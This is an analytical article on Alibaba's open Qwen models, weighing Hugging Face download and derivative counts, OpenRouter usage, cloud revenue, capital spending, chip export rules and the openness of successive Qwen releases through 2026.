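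Even 2 points, or about $7 billion, is a lot to attribute to downloads. At 20 times earnings, the downloads would have to add about $360 million to Alibaba's annual profit to justify it. Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu of Bloomberg Intelligence noted that the cloud business's quarterly adjusted profit before interest and tax had risen by just $132 million in the year to September 2025. They accepted the 700 million figure but still thought Alibaba was "unlikely to profit meaningfully from this success", because in their view it was in effect subsidising China's adoption of AI. Investors may have been more hopeful, and share prices can rise without being justified.

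The subtraction could understate the effect if investors took Qwen's popularity as a sign that Chinese AI in general was winning. They would then have bought Baidu and others as well, and those gains would count as market movement in the sums above. The expected DeepSeek model may have lifted shares in the same way. Some of the 4.5-point rise in the index might therefore reflect enthusiasm for open Chinese models rather than for anything Alibaba alone had done.

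A reasonable guess is that Qwen's downloads accounted for one or two points of the roughly ten-point rise in Alibaba's shares on 12 January, though the evidence is also consistent with anything from zero to four. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the exact time the South China Morning Post published its story would narrow this range considerably. If Alibaba's shares jumped within minutes of publication and Baidu's and Meituan's did not, it would be hard to attribute the jump to anything but the story.

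## What Qwen's download figures measure

The 700 million downloads reported on the day Alibaba's shares jumped were requests for files, not a count of people or companies. One engineer can unintentionally make thousands of requests in a month, and a bank can make one request and then serve a million customers with the model. Qwen's lead over other open models is too wide for these problems to explain, but the totals are a poor guide to how many people use Qwen, let alone how many pay Alibaba.

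### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model on Hugging Face normally includes one or more huge files of weights and small files such as config.json, which describes the network's structure. To avoid counting one download several times, the site counts only requests for particular files, by default config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for such a file counts, even a HEAD request, in which a program asks for details about a file without fetching it. Common software for running models sends these requests to check whether the copy on disk is up to date, so someone who has already downloaded a model can add to its total each time they start it.

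According to Hugging Face's documentation, the figures "are not deduplicated by user". The company sells data on unique downloaders as an extra to organisations on its Enterprise Plus plan.

Many repeat downloads are automated. Software teams often have a server test their program whenever someone changes the code, and each test may start on a new virtual machine with an empty disk. If those tests download a Qwen model 50 times a day, they add 1,500 downloads in a month without adding a user. Testers prefer small models because they load quickly. Lambert and Brand explain in *The ATOM Report* (2026) that this is one reason a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

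Other problems make the count too low. A company may download a model from Hugging Face once and copy it to a thousand of its own servers. Cloud providers can do the same for all their customers. Some users, especially in China, get models from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site, and don't appear in Hugging Face's figures. The number Alibaba advertises may therefore include few of the users it most wants, those who run Qwen on its cloud.

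### Where the 700 million came from

Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who track open models at Interconnects AI, provide the best check on the two AIBase estimates that Lahiri relayed, Qwen's total of 700 million downloads and its December lead over the next eight model families combined. Hugging Face gave them monthly data for the leading developers up to July 2025, and their own software has recorded the public totals daily since then.

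Lambert and Brand counted 942.1 million Qwen downloads by the start of March 2026, including 153.6 million in February, so the total at the end of January was about 788 million. They don't give a separate figure for January, but if it was between December's 87.5 million and February's 153.6 million, the total on 9 January was between 680 and 726 million. AIBase's estimate falls within that range.

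The December claim is also roughly right. Qwen had 87.5 million downloads that month, and Lambert and Brand counted 61.3 million for Meta's Llama, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* made the same comparison in early 2026, and AIBase may have got it from there. The list leaves out Google and Microsoft, which both have models that people download far more often than any of MiniMax's, so the eight are not really the next eight after Qwen. Including Google probably wouldn't have changed the result, since it would have needed over 26 million downloads in December alone. Its three models in Lambert and Brand's lists of the most downloaded had only 71 million in total from their release to late May.

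Alibaba's claim of one billion downloads by 21 January is harder to explain. At the rates above, Qwen would have gained 34 to 60 million downloads in the twelve days after AIBase's report, not 300 million. Alibaba must have been counting something else. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their data for the years before July 2025. They also left out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can find similar passages. Alibaba publishes both kinds and may have counted them, along with downloads from ModelScope.

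Another count suggests that the figure of one billion was not exaggerated. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, put the small Qwen2.5 models alone at more than 750 million downloads in 2025, which exceeds AIBase's figure for all Qwen models since 2023. The totals of 700 million and one billion probably differ because each party included different models and requests.

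### The August figures

On 14 August 2026 Hugging Face published a report that put Qwen at 2,045 million downloads so far that year, Google at 418 million and Meta at 227 million. Alibaba announced a total of more than 3 billion at about the same time. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* treated the two Qwen figures as rival measurements of the same thing and described Alibaba's as about a third larger. (It is nearly half as large again. Hugging Face's is about a third smaller.)

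The figures cover different periods and platforms. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes the 3 billion as a running total for all platforms, whereas Hugging Face counted only its own downloads in 2026. Rai reported that Qwen's 3 billion downloads had come in the past six months. This is almost certainly a mistake, because it would require 500 million a month when Hugging Face was recording about 290 million. China Daily's version is consistent with a total of one billion by late January and roughly two billion downloads since.

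| Date in 2026 | Qwen downloads | Counted by | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | over 700 million | AIBase | Hugging Face, running total, estimated |
| 21 January | 1 billion | Alibaba | Running total, method unclear |
| Start of March | 942 million | Lambert and Brand | Hugging Face, language models only, since November 2023, early spikes removed |
| 14 August | 2,045 million | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 2026 only |
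| Mid-August | over 3 billion | Alibaba | All platforms, running total |

Each row uses a different method, so the drop in the second column between January and March does not show that Qwen lost downloads.

The newest figures, for September, come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026). They need more caution than the rest because AI models wrote and checked the article. It used a public record of Hugging Face's rolling 30-day download counts and credited each download to the original model's maker, even if someone else had uploaded the copy. By this method, Qwen had 51% of the language-model downloads tracked, up from 29% a year earlier and 7% in July 2024. Meta had 4.6%, and its downloads had fallen by 19% in a year while the total nearly tripled.

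According to the same article, 38% of Qwen's September downloads were of copies on other people's accounts. Meta's 40.8 million downloads and its share of the market imply a total of about 890 million downloads, about 450 million of them for Qwen. About 280 million of those would be from Alibaba's own pages. That is close to the monthly average in Hugging Face's report, which makes the September figures more believable. Counting only downloads from Alibaba's own pages misses a large part of Qwen's use.

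### Mostly small models, and few of them

Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. Twenty-seven of the 70 are Qwen models, with about 1.3 billion downloads between them. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for 88% of those downloads, and models with more than 50 billion account for less than 4%. Four models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, account for nearly half.

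Most Qwen downloads are therefore of models small enough to run on a laptop or gaming computer, not the very large ones that Eddie Wu expects people to run in the cloud.

Small models account for most downloads across Hugging Face, not just within the Qwen family. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads among models that state their size. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is an embedding model that got about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, three-quarters as many as the entire Qwen family. It has roughly 23 million parameters and needs about a three-thousandth as much computation per token as a 72-billion-parameter model. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July and found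 that the top ten had 24.8% of the downloads. Friedman warned that spending on computing need not follow the same pattern, and it almost certainly doesn't.

Success among small models could also hide weakness among large ones. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek had 47% of downloads in the largest class, above 250 billion parameters, which is the only class where Qwen lacked a clear lead. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age:

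relative adoption = downloads after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after t days.

Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its class at the same age, which gave it a score of 4.8. The largest model of that generation, with 397 billion parameters, scored 10.1 after 30 days and 5.85 after 90. On this measure, Alibaba's large models were doing better in 2026 than their raw downloads suggest. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters scored higher still, at about 20 after six months.

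Downloads also favour old models. According to theCUBE Research, no model from 2026 was among the year's 25 most downloaded, and only one of those 25 was also among the 25 that users liked most. Hugging Face (2026) cites research that found people stay engaged with an open model for about six weeks on average. Both findings can be true if most models lose users quickly while a few are built into software that keeps downloading them for years. Qwen's total would therefore keep growing for some time even if Alibaba stopped releasing models, which makes it a slow and unreliable sign of whether developers want Alibaba's latest work.

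*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) has the longest record, covering weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face reports from this research that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% to 39%, largely because individuals and small groups were compressing and adapting other people's models. A minority of downloads shifted to much larger models, which raised the mean size from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million.

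Longpre and colleagues' data covers 2.2 billion downloads over five years, barely more than Hugging Face reported for Qwen alone in part of 2026. Downloads have grown very fast, but not fast enough to explain this, so the two sources must have counted them differently.

### Derivative models

Derivative models seem a better sign of commitment than downloads, because someone has to make and upload each one. In August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its report. Hugging Face counted 82,506 for Google, and Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta. According to the report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year.

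The count of Qwen derivatives already depended on the definition in March, when Hugging Face found more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba's figure in January, two months earlier, was already 180,000, so the company seems to have used the wider definition all along. Uploaders choose their own tags, so a Qwen tag doesn't prove that a model is built on Qwen's weights. The narrower count is safer, though it will miss derivatives whose makers never said which model they started from.

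Many derivatives involve little work. Compressing a Qwen model to fit on a laptop counts as making one, as does spending months training a model on a company's medical records. Lambert and Brand leave out compressed copies for home use and anything with five or fewer downloads. With those excluded, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. This is probably the best evidence that developers prefer Qwen, because automated tests don't train new models. Spam can still distort the measure, though, and Lambert and Brand blame it for an odd jump in June 2024.

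### What people run through a paid service

OpenRouter sells developers access to models from many companies. It records how many tokens each model processes, so it measures use rather than downloads. Qwen leads in downloads but not on OpenRouter. In January 2026 DeepSeek accounted for 31.1% of the tokens that open models processed there. Xiaomi, better known for phones, accounted for 27.2%, almost all of it from a model it had released the month before. DeepSeek had about 128 million downloads on Hugging Face by then, far fewer than Qwen.

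Similarly, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, a Wallstreetcn article by 龙, reports that the six most popular models on OpenRouter in the summer all came from Chinese developers. The article names Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, but not Alibaba.

OpenRouter's data is biased against Qwen. Lambert and Brand received figures only for each month's ten busiest open models, so a company whose use is spread over dozens of models can look absent when it isn't. The data also excludes people who run a small Qwen model on their own machine or buy directly from Alibaba Cloud. Rankings also change quickly, as Xiaomi's rise shows. Still, OpenRouter's users have chosen to run models on someone else's computers, as Alibaba hopes Qwen's adopters will, and most of them were choosing other companies' models.

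### What a lead in downloads is worth

There is strong evidence that developers use Qwen more than any other open model family. Qwen leads Google by nearly five to one in Hugging Face's count for 2026, so it would still be ahead if three-quarters of its downloads were excluded. Automated tests inflate every family's total, and they may inflate Qwen's more because it has so many small models, but they are unlikely to account for a lead that large. Derivative models provide separate evidence of Qwen's lead.

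Investors needed to know how much computing all this would lead people to buy from Alibaba, which the download figures don't measure. The figures are equally consistent with one in 10,000 downloads leading to a new cloud customer and with one in a million doing so. With 2,045 million downloads, Alibaba would have gained about 200,000 customers in seven months at the first rate and about 2,000 at the second.

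Alibaba could get more detailed download data than it has published. Hugging Face offers its Enterprise Plus customers anonymised logs of individual requests for their models and counts of unique downloaders. The number of unique downloaders would be much smaller than 3 billion and more informative, though it still wouldn't show which of them became Alibaba customers.

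## What the investment has cost and earned

In the year to September 2026, Alibaba spent about 174 billion yuan on long-lived assets, mostly chips, servers and data centres. Its cloud revenue rose by 59 billion yuan to 194 billion over the same period. Customers are clearly paying for its computing, which the download figures could not show. The accounts don't record how many of those customers came because of the free Qwen models.

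### The pledge and how it grew

In February 2025, Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 32 billion yuan a quarter if spread evenly. Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025) notes that the company did not say how it would divide the money or which projects it would support.

Alibaba's capital expenditure goes mainly on computers and data centres, logistics facilities, and land and offices, according to its *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results and Interim Results* (2025). Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, put the AI and cloud part at about 120 billion yuan for the four quarters to September 2025. Purchases of property and equipment, excluding office campuses, came to about 125 billion yuan in those quarters, so nearly all of that spending was for AI and cloud. Total capital expenditure is therefore a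 fair measure of progress on the pledge, although it excludes the rent Alibaba pays for space in other companies' data centres, which counts as a running cost.

The plan soon began to look too small. Eddie Wu promised in September 2025 to go beyond it, and in November Alibaba's managers signalled that 380 billion might not be enough, according to what appears to be a machine-made summary of the results by VectorShift. On 29 January 2026 the Chinese business news outlet LatePost reported a figure of 480 billion, about a quarter more. In May the managers told investors that spending would probably exceed the plan, according to a similar summary from VectorShift. None of this amounted to a new pledge with a number attached. In November 2026 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, an article for Tencent News, still gave the commitment as more than 380 billion. (Tencent also competes with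 Alibaba in cloud computing.)

Alibaba's capital expenditure came to about 244 billion yuan between April 2025 and September 2026. If the three years began with the financial year in April 2025, Alibaba had spent 64% of the planned 380 billion in half the time. The remaining 136 billion would last less than three quarters at the latest rate. If Alibaba instead kept up that rate until March 2028, the total would reach almost 550 billion, almost 70 billion more than LatePost's figure of 480 billion.

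### Five quarters of accounts

The table gives the main figures in billions of yuan, with growth measured against the same quarter a year earlier. Figures up to June 2026 come from Alibaba's own results. Those for September 2026 come from reports of its results by 饶, EconoTimes (*Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow*, 2026) and 程 (*连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, Beijing News, 2026).

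| Quarter to | Capital expenditure | Cloud revenue | Cloud growth | External cloud growth | AI-related revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | 31.5 | 39.8 | 34% | 29% | not given | −21.8 |
| Dec 2025 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 36% | 35% | not given | +11.3 |
| March 2026 | about 26.7 | 41.6 | 38% | 40% | 9.0 | −17.3 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | 48.4 | 45% | 45% | 12.4 | −44.7 |
| Sept 2026 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 53% | 64% | 17.9 | −34.5 |

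The capital expenditure for the March 2026 quarter is an estimate. Alibaba (2026) reported 9.4 billion yuan of cash from operations and a free cash outflow of 17.3 billion, and the difference of 26.7 billion is roughly what it spent on equipment. The same calculation gives 24.7 billion for the December quarter, but Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) reports capital expenditure of 29.0 billion. The figures differ mainly because Alibaba leaves spending on office campuses out of its free cash flow. The March estimate could therefore be a few billion too low.

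Spending then jumped in the June quarter to 75% more than a year earlier. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributes the increase to the timing of purchases, additional ordinary processors for the AI agents it expected customers to adopt, and higher prices for chip components. Only the additional processors clearly mean more computing for customers. A shipment that arrives in June instead of March doesn't change the total for the full year, and higher prices mean each yuan buys less. One quarter's spending is therefore a poor guide to how fast Alibaba is adding capacity. Averaging the last two quarters is safer and gives 59 billion yuan per quarter.

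In the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba combined its cloud segment, Cloud Intelligence Group, with its chip design unit, T-Head, to form AI Cloud and Compute Services, and it restated earlier figures to match. The restatement raised revenue for the June quarter of 2025 only from 33.40 billion yuan to 33.42 billion, presumably because T-Head's main customer was Alibaba's own cloud. The growth rates in the table are therefore comparable. Profit figures are less comparable, because including T-Head lowered the segment's profit for the June quarter of 2025 from about 3.0 billion yuan to 2.4 billion.

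Some of the cloud segment's revenue comes from Alibaba's other businesses, such as its shopping sites, so growth in external revenue is the better measure of outside demand. Alibaba's quarterly results usually give only the growth rate for external revenue, but the amount can be estimated. Wu said AI-related products made up 30% of external cloud revenue in the March quarter. AI-related revenue was 9.0 billion yuan, so external revenue was about 30 billion, or 72% of the segment's total. The interim accounts for the six months to September 2025 show the same share. On that basis, outside customers paid Alibaba about 29 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025 and about 47 billion a year later, which accounts for about 18 billion of the 21 billion increase in cloud revenue.

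Large one-off hardware sales do not seem to have inflated this growth. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026) reports that recurring revenue from external customers, which excludes sales of computing equipment, grew by 67%, slightly faster than external revenue as a whole.

### Rising profit and shrinking cash

The cloud business became more profitable while Alibaba as a whole was using up cash. Alibaba measures a segment's profit by adjusted EBITA, which is profit before interest, tax and certain other costs, such as employees' share awards. By this measure, the cloud business's margin rose from about 10% in the September quarter of 2025 to 14.5% a year later, when the business earned 8.8 billion yuan.

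Free cash flow and profit can diverge because of depreciation. When Alibaba buys a server, it pays the full price at once but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use it. A server that costs 100,000 yuan and lasts five years reduces free cash flow by 100,000 yuan in the first year but profit by only 20,000. In the June quarter, the whole group spent 67.7 billion yuan on new assets and recorded about 11.8 billion in depreciation.

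Much of Alibaba's recent spending has yet to reduce its cloud profit. The company spent 118 billion yuan on assets in the June and September quarters. Assuming these last five years on average, they will add about 5.9 billion yuan of depreciation to each quarter, some of which was already in the September figures. The full 5.9 billion is two-thirds of what the cloud business earned that quarter, so the new equipment will have to bring in a lot of new revenue just to keep profit where it is.

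According to 饶, Wu has said that Alibaba can recover its spending on AI computing within three years. To recover the 118 billion yuan in that time, Alibaba would need to earn almost 10 billion a quarter after electricity, staff and other running costs. Cloud revenue rose by 12.5 billion between the June and September quarters, so the claim is not outlandish. But outsiders cannot check it because Alibaba does not report what the new machines earn.

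AI accounts for only part of Alibaba's free cash outflow, which came to 107 billion yuan over the five quarters in the table. For most of that time the company was also losing heavily on food delivery. It attributed the outflow in the March quarter to quick commerce, the cost of attracting users to the Qwen app, and cloud infrastructure. By September the delivery losses were shrinking. 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报* (2026) reports that this and larger advance payments from cloud customers partly offset the extra spending on the cloud. Alibaba still has to provide the computing those customers have paid for.

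E-commerce currently pays for much of Alibaba's AI investment. The e-commerce group earned 38.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, more than four times as much as the cloud business. Net profit tripled to 64.5 billion yuan, but that figure is less useful because interest and investment gains alone came to 73.3 billion before tax, mostly from a rise in the value of Alibaba's shares in other companies.

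### What the models cost

In the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba began reporting the cost of developing Qwen in a separate segment, AI Labs and Applications, instead of within "All Others". The segment includes the model laboratories, the Qwen consumer app and QwenWork, an AI agent for offices. This makes it easier to compare the cost of Qwen with the cloud business's profit.

The table shows the two segments side by side, with profit in billions of yuan. The cloud segment's figure for September 2025 is calculated from its reported growth.

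| Quarter to | Cloud and chips | Models and apps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2.4 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Sept 2025 | about 4.0 | −3.4 | about 0.6 |
| June 2026 | 5.6 | −13.9 | −8.2 |
| Sept 2026 | 8.8 | −10.5 | −1.7 |

Alibaba's AI and cloud businesses together lost money in both quarters of 2026 for which figures exist, despite the cloud's rapid growth. The combined loss fell by about four-fifths between the June and September quarters, and another improvement of similar size would bring a profit in the next quarter. But the Qwen app makes this hard to predict. Alibaba attributes part of the losses to the cost of running models for the app's users, which rises with use.

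The 10.5 billion yuan includes closed models and two applications, and Alibaba would have trained many of the open models even without releasing them, so the figure does not measure what it cost to release models openly. Alibaba does not publish what it spends on training, or how much of that goes to models it later releases.

### The share sale

In August 2026 Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares. 饶 reports that the company plans to spend all of it on AI, mainly on infrastructure. At the end-of-June exchange rate, this was about 69 billion yuan, enough to cover two quarters of free cash outflow at September's rate of outflow.

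Alibaba had ample funds before the sale, with 475 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June. But that was down from 574 billion nine months earlier, and the company had debts of about 263 billion at the end of 2025. The sale is a little odd because Alibaba had been returning money to its shareholders. It bought back $162 million of its shares in the June quarter and was due to pay a dividend of about $2.5 billion in July. In August it raised about four times the amount of the dividend from investors.

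Wu expects several expensive years. If he expected only one, Alibaba could simply have used its savings instead of selling shares. He told investors in November that spending would be highest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028, once T-Head's chips were available in larger numbers. If outflows continued at 34.5 billion yuan a quarter until the middle of 2028, Alibaba would use up about another 240 billion yuan. It could afford this even without the share sale, but would have much less left to cover a failed product or another price war. Selling shares passed part of that risk to shareholders, who now own a smaller part of any eventual profit.

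### Did free models cause the growth?

Joe Tsai argues that people who adopt free models will rent computing from Alibaba. Cloud revenue has grown fast, which is consistent with his argument, and the timing fits too. Alibaba's AI-related revenue at least doubled year on year in each of the thirteen quarters to September 2026, starting with the quarter to September 2023, in which Alibaba published its first open Qwen models.

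Alibaba's cloud growth is weak evidence that its open models increased revenue. Demand for AI was rising quickly everywhere in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and sales of a new product line can easily double from a low base. The cloud business would probably have grown quickly without open models. Alibaba does not report revenue from users of its open Qwen models, so the only way to judge their effect is to consider other explanations for the growth.

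A shortage of chips is the most important rival explanation. Suppose Alibaba has 100 racks of AI servers and customers want to rent 130. If free Qwen models then attract more developers and demand rises to 150, Alibaba can still rent out only 100, so its revenue rises only if it raises prices. If it had 200 racks, the same free models would bring in rent on 20 more. During a shortage, therefore, revenue depends on how quickly a provider can install machines, and a popular free model mostly adds to the number of customers waiting.

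Several facts suggest that Alibaba's position in 2026 was closer to the first case. Wu has said that spending must come first for the business to grow quickly. Customers were paying more in advance, as people tend to do when they fear missing out, though a discount could have the same effect. Cloud revenue grew by 26% in a single quarter, just after Alibaba's largest purchases of equipment. The release of the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters, may also have brought in customers that quarter, but it came in August, halfway through the quarter, and is unlikely to explain so much growth so soon.

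Closed models explain some of the growth, but probably not most of it. Alibaba sells metered access to its open and closed models through Model Studio, whose customer base grew eightfold in the year to March 2026, according to Alibaba. VectorShift put annualised revenue from this kind of service at just over 8 billion yuan in May. That is about 2 billion a quarter, or a little over a fifth of AI-related revenue. Much of the rest presumably came from renting out machines. The metered share has probably grown since, because the managers were aiming for 30 billion by the end of the year.

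Many of the companies that rent those machines may have no use for Qwen. In explaining its growth in the September quarter, Alibaba mentioned AI laboratories training and running their own models, as well as customers in cars, robotics, finance and biotechnology. By the spring, more than 30 carmakers and self-driving companies were using T-Head's chips through Alibaba Cloud. A company that trains driving software on its own road videos needs a lot of computing power but may not need a language model. By the summer, more than 650 external customers were using the chips.

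Some of the growth also came from outside AI-related products. AI-related revenue rose by at least 9 billion yuan in the year to the September quarter, about half of the estimated increase in external revenue. Much of the rest could have come from ordinary computing and storage. Alibaba's managers think AI is driving demand for those as well, and they may be right, but the link to a free Qwen model would be even weaker.

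Alibaba's growing market share is one piece of evidence in its favour. The research firm Omdia put its share of China's AI cloud market at 35.8% in the first half of 2025 and 38.1% for the full year, which implies about 40% in the second half. A general boom alone would not have raised Alibaba's share, so it must have been doing something better than its rivals. Its advantage may have been offering the most popular open models, or having more chips, including its own.

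Qwen probably brought some customers to Alibaba's cloud, as it did with Singapore's Sea-Lion programme. Free models are less likely to have caused most of an 18 billion yuan rise in quarterly external revenue, because large parts of that rise have simpler explanations. Their contribution could be a few per cent of the increase or a good deal more, and the published accounts do not narrow that range.

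Alibaba could narrow it considerably without revealing anything about individual customers. The table lists four things the company could publish and the result that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | What Alibaba could publish | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Free Qwen models bring customers | Spending by new customers who had used an open Qwen model first | They spend far more than similar new customers who had not |
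| Chips are scarce | The share of AI servers in use, and waiting times | Almost every server is rented and customers are waiting |
| Closed models sell well | Model Studio revenue, divided into open Qwen, closed Qwen and other companies' models | Closed Qwen models bring in most of it |
| Other firms are training their own models | Revenue from rented machines, by customer and purpose | AI laboratories and carmakers account for most of it |

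The third row would be the easiest to fill in, because Alibaba has to know which model answers each request in order to charge for it. The fourth is harder, since a customer who rents a whole machine can run anything on it, so Alibaba may have to ask which model they use. The first needs the most care, because people who try a free model are already interested in AI and might have become good customers anyway. Here too, the fairest comparison is with similar firms that started with DeepSeek.

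If the chip shortage ends and Alibaba has idle machines, its revenue will depend more on attracting customers and less on finding chips. If Tsai is right, sales should then rise visibly after Alibaba releases a popular open model.

### The chip rules and the lower outlook

The shortage may instead get worse. On 16 November 2026, three days before Alibaba announced its September results, the United States published draft rules on chips. Wu told investors that governments in several regions were changing their policies on computing, and that this would affect Alibaba's long-term plans for data centres in China and abroad. According to 饶, Wu said new export controls would affect next year's products and services and that supplies were uncertain.

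He therefore expects cloud revenue to grow by between 30% and 45% next year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter. The difference between 30% and 45% growth is about 29 billion yuan, based on cloud revenue over the past four quarters. Alibaba may also lower its overall investment plan and its long-term computing target, which is to have data centres that can draw 20 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Wu called this a preliminary assessment, and draft rules can change before they take effect.

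He did not lower his 2030 target of more than $100 billion a year in external cloud revenue at a 20% profit margin. External revenue is now roughly $28 billion a year, by the estimate above. To reach $100 billion, it would have to grow for four years at about 37% a year, close to the middle of next year's range. This is possible, but Alibaba may have less computing than it had planned, in which case it would need to earn more from each machine, by charging more or by selling more of its own models and software along with the hardware.

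Alibaba's own chips are supposed to fill part of the gap. T-Head announced a new AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, in September and plans to release it commercially in the first quarter of 2027. Wu's forecast of positive cash flow in late 2028 depends on T-Head's suppliers delivering in quantity, so a delay would reduce what the cloud business can sell and prolong the cash outflows. If Alibaba cut its investment plan, free cash flow would improve sooner, but growth would slow.

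The lower outlook is also the best evidence yet of what has been driving the cloud's growth. Wu lowered his forecast because Alibaba might not get enough chips, and he did not say that customers were losing interest. If chip supply limits Alibaba's sales, some of the demand that free Qwen models create will go to other providers with machines to rent.

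## How open Alibaba has remained

Alibaba kept its best model closed in 2025, a year it later praised for its "commitment to openness". The Decoder reported that Qwen3-Max, the flagship launched that September, was not open source and that people could use it through Alibaba's chat site or paid interface. The company first published the weights of a Max model in August 2026, but it kept the next one, Qwen4-Max, closed when it launched in November. It released smaller models throughout this period.

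Alibaba made no promises about future models in its January statement, so it has not broken its word. Its releases show what the commitment covers more clearly than the statement does.

### The record

The table lists the main releases from January 2025 to early December 2026. Sizes are total parameters in billions, though many of the models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The dates for Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 come from the *Qwen3* page on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, and may be a day or so late.

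| Date | Model | Size | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | not published | Closed | – |
| 29 Apr 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6 to 235 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Sept 2025 | Qwen3-Max | about 1,000 | Closed | – |
| Sept 2025 | Qwen3-VL | 235 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Early 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 0.8 to 397 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 17 and 23 Apr 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B | 35 and 27 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
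| 22 Apr 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | not published | Closed | – |
| 21 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | not published | Closed | – |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2,400 | Open, text only | Custom, with revenue thresholds |
| 14 Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Late Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125, plus 51 | Open | May fall outside the EU's open-source exemption |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2,400, plus 328 | Closed | – |
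| 4 Dec 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35, plus about 22 | Open | Apache 2.0 |

(The "plus" figures are mostly for a large table in which the newer models look up short fragments of text. It adds parameters but very little computation.)

When Alibaba launched Qwen3 in April 2025, it said all the models were open source, according to Fortune (2025). Within five months, it added Qwen3-Max, which was not open source.

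Stan wrote that Qwen4-Max stays closed "unlike earlier Qwen flagships", but of the six Max models in the table, only Qwen3.8-Max was open. The newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms that Alibaba had previously offered its Max models only through its own services, starting with the first in January 2025. Stan's claim is stronger if "flagship" means the largest model of a generation, whatever its name. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, was open, and so was the largest Qwen3 model before Qwen3-Max. Even so, Alibaba has usually kept its Max models closed since early 2025, and it returned to that practice with Qwen4-Max.

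Alibaba also sold access to one of its open models. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* describes Qwen3.5-Plus as a hosted version of the 397-billion-parameter model, with built-in tools and room for longer prompts. Customers could instead download the open model's weights for free.

That 397-billion-parameter model is still the largest in the table under Apache 2.0. Excluding lookup tables, no later model under that licence has more than 35 billion parameters. The larger open models have, or may have, more conditions attached. The EU's AI Act exempts makers of freely licensed models from some of its documentation rules, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the licence of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may not qualify. A company that wants a large Qwen model it can use freely therefore had a better choice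 in early 2026 than it has now.

### The departures and the reorganisation

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, resigned in March 2026, soon after the release of Qwen3.5, with a post that read "Bye my beloved qwen." The Chinese technology site 36Kr reported that four other members of the team had also resigned. In January, the same month Alibaba celebrated its open models, Lin had said publicly that the team was "stretched thin" and that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources".

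On 16 March Alibaba set up the Alibaba Token Hub, which brought several AI teams under Eddie Wu's direct leadership. The next day it launched Wukong, an AI agent app for businesses. These dates come from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 36% as AI Strategy Pays Off* (2026), which attributes the resignations to the restructuring. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* instead describes closer supervision by senior managers as Alibaba's response to the resignations. Both accounts could be partly right, since people often hear about a reorganisation and leave over it before the company announces it.

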